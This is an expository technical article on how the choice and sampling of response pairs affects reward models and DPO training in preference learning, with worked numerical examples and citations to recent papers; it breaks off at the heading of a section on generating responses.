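# Pairwise comparison designs for learning from human preference data

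## What one comparison tells a learner

Developers train language models partly on pairwise comparisons, which are judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They like comparisons because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good answer or score one. But each choice carries little information, so it matters a lot which pairs developers ask about. A comparison design is the rule that determines which pairs go to a judge, and how many times.

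Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s for tournament results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted it to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, then used the fitted model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate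 reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Rewards and win chances

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good that response is. Nobody can look up the rewards that people have in mind, so a learner has to infer them from choices, and for that it needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

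$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88 per cent if it is higher by 2, and 98 per cent if it is higher by 4. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points also predicts the chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

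A single label is therefore weak evidence. If $y_1$ wins once, it may be ahead by 4 or by 0.5, or it may be behind, since a response that trails by 1 still wins 27 per cent of the time. Estimating the size of the difference requires repeated labels or many related pairs. If $y_1$ wins 73 of 100 independent judgements, the estimated difference is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

Repeating the comparison cannot reveal the level of the rewards, however. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the same win chance as rewards of 103 and 101, because the formula contains only the difference. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, and note that equivalent functions give identical preference probabilities. So we cannot learn from comparisons within prompts whether the best answer to one question deserves a higher reward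 than the best answer to another. Practitioners fix the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that answers written by people scored zero on average. The scale of the rewards, by contrast, can be estimated with enough labels, because doubling all the rewards would turn a 73 per cent win chance into 88 per cent.

Differences in reward also add up along chains. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should beat it 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This saves many labels, provided that some chain of comparisons connects the responses. The model can also fail here, because preferences may run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry model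 to labels that break its assumption still gives a definite result, the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest to the preferences in the data. That member may still fit those preferences poorly.

Human judges also press the wrong button sometimes, even on the easiest pairs. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it makes the better response ever closer to certain to win as its lead grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which lowers the win chance for a lead of 4 from 98 to 93 per cent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair had the same difference in reward and the labellers answered independently, that rate would imply a difference of about 1.6. Real data will mix close pairs with easy ones, so this is only a rough guide to the noise in human labels.

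### From comparisons to a policy

There are two main routes from a pile of labels to a better policy. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model: a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The developer fits it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

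where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner of a labelled pair), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and one such ranking supplies between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one example.

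Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards responses with high scores. Pushed far enough, this finds responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model from which training starts, and maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

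The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree, and it grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produced. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is penalised.

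This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This follows from writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest there. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Adding a constant to every reward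 for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the best policy does not depend on the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons leave unknown.

The newer route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same solution. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

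$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains of the reward, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with trainable parameters $\theta$, is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Put the difference between two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the DPO loss follows:

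$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT.

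The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.02 once the chosen response leads by 4 in implicit reward, and it is 0.98 if the chosen response trails by 4. The expression does not contain the true reward gap, meaning the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so a pair in which the chosen response is barely better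 starts with the same weight as a pair in which it is far better. A response that appears in no pair has no term in the gradient. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that nothing in the loss then directly raises its probability, however good it is.

In theory the two routes share an optimum, but with a finite number of labels they can produce different policies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the penalty, which acts throughout reinforcement learning, whereas in DPO the constraint holds only at the optimal solution. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse an extreme case in which each pair has one label, no response appears in two pairs, and the policy can set each response's probability freely. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the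 implicit reward gap. It keeps falling as $u$ grows, so its minimum lies at infinity for any value of $\beta$, though $\beta$ can slow the approach. A hundred labels on the same pair, split 73 to 27, would put the minimum at about $u = 1$. With one label, the probability of the rejected response can go to zero, and that of the chosen response can also fall close to zero without raising the loss. The case is simplified, but most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, and the policies have billions of parameters.

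### Two sources of labels

Much of the advice on which pairs to use depends on who or what supplies the labels. When people supply them, labels are scarce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, and that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Generating another response costs little by comparison. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore concludes that a developer should generate a large candidate pool for each prompt and send only selected pairs to the annotators. It treats the design as a probability distribution over all the pairs within prompts, from which the developer draws as many as the budget allows. The developer doesn't know the reward gap at that point, because the labels are needed to estimate it.

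In the other situation, a reward model already exists and scores every candidate. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe, which is to sample five responses to each prompt from the model in training, score them, and train with DPO, using the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected (max-min pairing). Labeling pairs then takes little extra work, because 5 scores are enough to label all 10 possible pairs. The paper goes up to 400 responses per prompt, which gives 79,800 pairs, too many for anyone to pay people to compare. The designer also knows the score gap of every pair in advance and can choose pairs by the size of that gap.

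A reward model's label differs from a human one in price, and also in how it is decided. The response with the higher score always wins, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 4, so the label doesn't depend on Bradley-Terry win probabilities and labelling the same pair again adds no information. A reward model also repeats its errors. If it overrates long answers, it does so on every pair, whereas a second human annotator may correct the first one's mistake. Three of Liu and colleagues' reward models agreed with held-out human judgements 71, 76 and 81 per cent of the time. The known gap between two responses is therefore a gap in estimated reward, and some pairs will be labelled the wrong way round.

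Scores can provide a training target that verdicts alone cannot. Fisch and colleagues replace the DPO loss with a squared error that trains the policy to make the difference in implicit reward match the difference in score. Because this target is finite, the difference in implicit reward no longer drifts to infinity, though the result can be no better than the scores.

Language models that act as judges fall in between, since they may return a verdict on a pair without any score. Liu and colleagues estimate that their labels often cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as a full human annotation. In one of their trials, however, filtering data with such judges alone improved the reward model by an average of 0.1 points across benchmarks, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points.

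### The order of the decisions

Whoever supplies the labels, the designer makes the same decisions in roughly the same order. The first is which model generates the responses and how many it generates for each prompt. The second is whether to score the responses before pairing them. This is possible even when people will do the labelling, because a rough reward model can predict the gaps that the annotators will then judge. The designer then chooses the pairs and the number of labels for each. With 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 1.2 million possible pairs, and having people judge each pair once at 50 cents a label would cost $600,000. Labelling one pair per prompt would cost $5,000, which would also buy five labels on each of 2,000 pairs. Finally, the designer decides whether to fit a reward model or train the policy directly, and how to handle ties and disagreement between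 annotators. It is better to make these last decisions before labelling starts, because some analyses need repeated labels on the same pair.

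## How the mix of pairs changes what is learned

Under ideal conditions, the choice of which pairs to label affects how precisely a model learns the rewards, but not which rewards it learns. This holds if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the model in training can represent the true rewards, the comparisons link all the responses, and labels are unlimited. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$, $n_{ij}$ the number of times the design compares them, and $u_i$ the model's reward for response $i$, which is a score for a reward model and an implicit reward for DPO. With unlimited labels, both routes minimise

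$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j) + (1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(u_j-u_i)\big]$$

Each bracket, taken alone, is best when $u_i-u_j$ equals the log-odds, $\log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the true difference in reward, so setting $u$ to the true rewards fits every pair at once, whatever the counts $n_{ij}$. With finite labels, the counts still affect precision. For a pair with a 73 per cent win chance, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.11 with 400. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a related result, that under Bradley-Terry the policy with the highest win rate against one opponent also has the highest against every other.

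Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this independence from the mix fragile. If the model is too limited or the raters disagree, there may be no setting of the model that fits all the pairs at once. The minimum is then a compromise that gives the most weight to the pairs with the most comparisons. Another problem arises when a rule such as max-min pairing builds the pairs, because the labels then no longer behave like Bradley-Terry choices. The next section covers the separate problem of responses that nobody samples.

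### A policy that cannot represent the true rewards

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1.0. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, plus a shared constant. No value of $\theta$ fits all three pairs:

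| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference in implicit reward | Value of $\theta$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ minus $y_2$ | −1 | $2\theta$ | −0.5 |
| $y_2$ minus $y_3$ | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 |
| $y_1$ minus $y_3$ | 1 | $\theta$ | 1 |

The best response is $y_2$, so $\theta$ should be negative. But a negative $\theta$ also puts $y_1$ below $y_3$, which contradicts the labels on that pair. DPO settles where the derivative of the loss is zero:

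$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big] - n_{23}\big[\sigma(-\theta)-\sigma(2)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big] = 0$$

With 10 comparisons of each pair, the solution is $\theta=-0.43$. The policy then produces $y_2$ 48 per cent of the time, and the average reward rises to 1.17. With 5 comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$, 5 of $y_2$ and $y_3$, and 50 of $y_1$ and $y_3$, the solution is $\theta=0.40$. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best response, $y_2$, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls to 0.895. If the first two counts stay at 5, $\theta$ changes sign once the number of comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_3$ passes about 18.

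More labels in the same proportions (5, 5 and 50) would give the same policy, because the calculation already uses exact win probabilities and the counts act only as weights. Every pair appears in the data, and the reference policy produces every response equally often. Two variants of DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and DPO-Positive, also reverse the order in this example, though their average reward falls only to 0.969.

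The general result behind the example is that DPO's implicit reward function solves

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward function, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit reward functions that the policy can express, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two win chances are. Geometrically, DPO projects the true rewards onto $\mathcal{R}$. If the true rewards lie in $\mathcal{R}$, the distance is zero for any weights, as in the ideal case. If they lie outside, the weights determine which point of $\mathcal{R}$ is nearest. In the example, $\mathcal{R}$ is a line in three-dimensional space, and changing the counts moves the projection along it far enough to reverse the order.

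A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so $\mathcal{R}$ leaves out most reward functions here too. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since a policy with one parameter is an extreme case. A separate reward model can partly avoid the problem because it doesn't have to share the policy's restrictions. It still minimises the same loss, and makes the same kind of compromise if it cannot represent the true rewards. If it learns the rewards accurately, reinforcement learning moves the one-parameter policy in the right direction whatever the pair counts were.

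Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward during training. Free offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy nothing to learn. The method therefore restricts them to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

Offsets of this kind would not change the result of reinforcement learning as long as the policy stays near the reference policy. In the example, this condition reduces to $\delta_1=\delta_2$. With $\theta=-0.5$ and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the totals equal the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Every pair now fits, so AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.5$ and an average reward of 1.20 with either set of counts. However, because of the restriction to policies near the reference, AuxDPO moves $\theta$ only half as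 far as exact maximisation of the regularised objective at $\beta=1$, which gives $\theta\approx-1.0$ and an average reward of 1.42.

For language models, AuxDPO uses two offsets per training pair and enforces the condition only approximately, with a penalty on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. With training pairs built from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6 per cent after DPO and 52.0 per cent after AuxDPO. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors. Its advantage was clear when the team trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This agrees with the theory, because both restrict the policy more. But the team never varied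 the pair counts in the language-model experiments, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from removing the dependence on those counts.

### Raters who disagree

A larger model would solve the problem in that example. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate it from a failure that no increase in size can cure. Differences between rewards always cancel around a triangle:

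$$(u_1-u_2)+(u_2-u_3)+(u_3-u_1)=0$$

In real preference data, the log-odds around a triple of responses need not sum to zero. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples and call the result the triangle-curl. They prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Circular preferences make it positive, but so can preferences with a consistent order, such as those pooled from different people who each follow Bradley-Terry.

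Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of raters:

| Response | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If we average the two groups' win chances, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 50.2 per cent of the time, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5 per cent, and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 52.0 per cent. The order is consistent, with $y_2$ first and $y_3$ last. But the log-odds around the triangle add up to −0.23 rather than 0, so no single set of rewards reproduces all three win chances.

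What DPO learns from such data depends on the normalised Borda count (NBC), named after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the designer samples responses to a prompt, then

$$\mathrm{NBC}(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to a randomly sampled alternative. Shirali and colleagues, adapting a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, prove that with unlimited data DPO's implicit rewards put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. To see why, suppose the designer draws both responses of a pair independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy can set each probability freely. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $u_i$ to zero gives

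$$\mathrm{NBC}(y_i) = \sum_j \mathcal{D}(y_j)\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $u_i$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. If the raters all share one set of Bradley-Terry rewards, the Borda count also ranks responses in the same order as those rewards, and the mix does no harm. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) draws on a similar equivalence between Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings when every voter ranks all the options.

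In the two-group example, $y_2$ has a tiny lead over $y_1$ when raters compare them directly, but $y_1$ does better against $y_3$. Their order therefore depends on how often $y_3$ is the opponent. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal sampling shares, raising the share of $y_3$ from 0.02 to 0.04 changes the top-ranked response from $y_2$ to $y_1$, even with infinite data, with the switch at about 0.037. The Borda counts of $y_1$ and $y_2$ differ by at most 0.1 percentage points at both 0.02 and 0.04, but with equal shares for all three responses, $y_1$ leads by 1.7 points, although $y_2$ has the higher average reward.

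Shirali and colleagues give a more realistic case using a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then computed the Borda counts. With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although it was no group's favourite and the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. Shifting 20 per cent of the sampling probability between answers changed which one came first. They chose this question as an illustration, but found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

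The result assumes that the designer draws both responses independently from one distribution. A designer who picks the pairs directly gives each response its own set of opponents, and the condition becomes $\sum_j n_{ij}[p_{ij}-\sigma(u_i-u_j)]=0$ for every $i$. The fit adjusts for the strength of those opponents, so a response that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons against weak opponents can rank below one that wins half of its comparisons against strong opponents. This adjustment is exact under the Bradley-Terry model, but with raters whose preferences differ it is approximate and depends on which responses were compared with each other.

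In general, no mix of pairs can recover the average reward. Suppose one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries (rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long), one third strongly prefer short ones (4, 1 and 0), and the rest slightly prefer medium ones (0, 1 and 0). The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But raters choose a medium summary over either of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, so DPO ranks it first under every sampling distribution. Shirali and colleagues prove that learning the average reward from anonymous comparisons is impossible, but that an approximate correction needs only a second label by the same rater for each comparison. This is a reason to record who gave each label.

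### Average win rates and near-duplicates

IPO depends on the mix even when Bradley-Terry holds. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and its optimum has a simple form, which Chen and colleagues use to study sampling. In the notation used here, it is

$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathrm{NBC}(y\mid x)/\beta}$$

IPO thus uses the average win rate as the reward. For example, two good responses with rewards of 4 and 3 almost always beat a poor one with a reward of 0, so comparisons with the poor one barely separate them. If 90 per cent of the sampled responses are the poor one and the good ones share the rest equally, the average win rates of the good ones differ by 0.05. If only 10 per cent are poor, they differ by 0.21. The order stays the same, but the second mix widens the gap between the good responses' log probabilities by about four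 times as much. Chen and colleagues prove that, under conditions which many Bradley-Terry preferences meet, sampling more of the better responses makes IPO's policy more concentrated on the best ones.

When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, the mix of pairs can also change the order of the responses. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other more than half the time. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees such a response the highest probability under IPO. For any given set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some distribution does give it the highest probability, and their proof uses one that favours better responses. A designer can use this result only if a first round of labels shows which responses are better. For some preferences with a consistent order, the best of $K$ responses can rank anywhere from first to second last, depending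 on the mix.

Near-duplicates change the mix without anyone intending it. Suppose that raters prefer one response to another at the following rates, in per cent, where a response counts as winning half the time against itself:

| Response | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ | Average, one copy of each | Average, three copies of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
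| $y_2$ | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 56 |
| $y_3$ | 45 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 25 |

The Condorcet winner is $y_1$, but $y_2$ has the higher average because it beats $y_3$ so often. If the generator produces two more responses almost identical to $y_2$, $y_1$ has the highest average instead. The copies add no new information about what people want, but they make $y_2$ a more frequent opponent, and $y_1$ does well against it.

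Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust to approximate clones, or near-duplicate answers. In a case study, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average reward to those about romance. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art received the highest average reward. They note that real answers to such a prompt may fall into less distinct groups, and the study doesn't measure how common clones are in real preference data.

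Their remedy gives each response a weight $w(y)$, the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and multiplies the loss for each pair by both weights. In a unit square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added very close to the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the others have 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris study, this weighting kept the average reward of each topic roughly the same with and without clones. However, the weights depend on how the designer defines the space and measures distances in it. Procaccia and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent each description as a list of numbers. With this method, the designer's view of which responses are alike affects the ranking in place of the generator's habits.

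### Pairs built by a rule

Max-min pairing and similar rules let the designer determine which kinds of response are chosen and which are rejected. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ be the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. Assuming the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, Pan and colleagues prove a formula for DPO's optimum that uses only these two distributions and the reference policy.

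The result follows from the ideal case. Take two texts $a$ and $b$. The dataset contains $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both texts, $a$ is therefore the chosen one with probability

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

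This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. It holds whether or not the judge's own preferences follow Bradley-Terry. DPO fits these labels perfectly when its implicit reward equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which means that

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For example, if $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimum is simply the distribution of the chosen responses.

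We can apply this to the best and worst of $n$ candidates. Suppose the reference policy generates the candidates and no two responses have the same score. Let $u$ be the reward quantile of a response, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. The best of $n$ candidates has quantile $u$ if one candidate is there and the other $n-1$ lie below, which gives a density of $nu^{n-1}$. For the worst, the others must lie above, and the density is $n(1-u)^{n-1}$. Dividing the two gives

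$$\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l} = \left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{n-1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{(n-1)/\beta}$$

Only the rank of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. The number of candidates and $\beta$ affect the optimum only through the exponent, so five candidates with $\beta=0.1$ have the same optimum as two with $\beta=0.025$. The exponent is 40 in both cases, which makes a response at the 90th percentile about $10^{38}$ times as likely, relative to the reference policy, as one at the median. No proper distribution satisfies the formula when the exponent is 1 or more, because the total probability is infinite. With a finite set of responses, the formula does give a distribution, but nearly all its probability is at the very top of the ranking.

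Replacing the worst candidate with a fresh random draw from the reference policy changes the density ratio to $nu^{n-1}$, which never exceeds $n$. With five candidates and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is the distribution of the best of 41 responses, which still strongly favors high scores but is a proper distribution.

### Why the formula is only a rough guide

The independence assumption fails even in simple cases. Suppose there are only two responses, and people always compare them with each other, choosing the better one 73 per cent of the time and rejecting it 27 per cent of the time. The formula gives the better response an implicit reward of $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ and the other $\log(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$, a difference of 2. But the loss is minimised at a difference of 1. The draws are not independent, because when one response is chosen, the other must be rejected.

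Max-min pairing breaks the assumption more severely. It takes both responses from one pool, so with fixed scores the same two texts never appear in both orders, however many pools the designer samples. If the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws from the two densities, the rejected one would have the higher score with probability $(n!)^2/(2n)!$, or once in 6 pairs for $n=2$ and once in 252 for $n=5$. These reversals would stop the implicit reward gap between two given responses from growing without limit.

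The loss then has no finite minimum, as in the one-label case that Fisch and colleagues analysed, but here more labels would not help. If a policy's implicit rewards have the same order as the scores, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss further. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* avoids this problem by restricting DPO to cases that meet a condition Lester Ford described in 1957. However the options are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Max-min pairs with fixed scores violate this condition because the top response never loses.

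So the outcome depends on how the policy moves during training and when training stops. Since every pair starts with the same weight, the first update depends only on $\pi_w-\pi_l$, and it makes no difference whether the two responses are independent. For max-min pairing, the initial push on a response, relative to how often the reference policy produces it, is proportional to $n[u^{n-1}-(1-u)^{n-1}]$. With five candidates, it compares with the formula's implicit reward as follows:

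| Reward quantile $u$ | Initial push | Implicit reward at the formula's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 18.4 |

The initial push cannot exceed 5, so early training treats all very good responses much alike, whereas the formula separates responses more sharply the better they are. Later updates come mostly from pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how far training shifts towards those pairs.

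Generalisation also matters, because most texts in a preference dataset appear only once or twice and a trained policy mostly produces new ones. The probabilities of these new texts depend on how the network extends what it has learned from the training pairs, which the formula does not cover. Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate, for instance if it ranks the pairs in the dataset better but moves probability to poor responses outside it. In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, the observed win rate matched that of DPO's theoretical optimum when $\beta$ was large but fell short of it when $\beta$ was small. They recommend measuring win rates directly to decide when to stop training, since the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide.

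## Generating the responses to be compared

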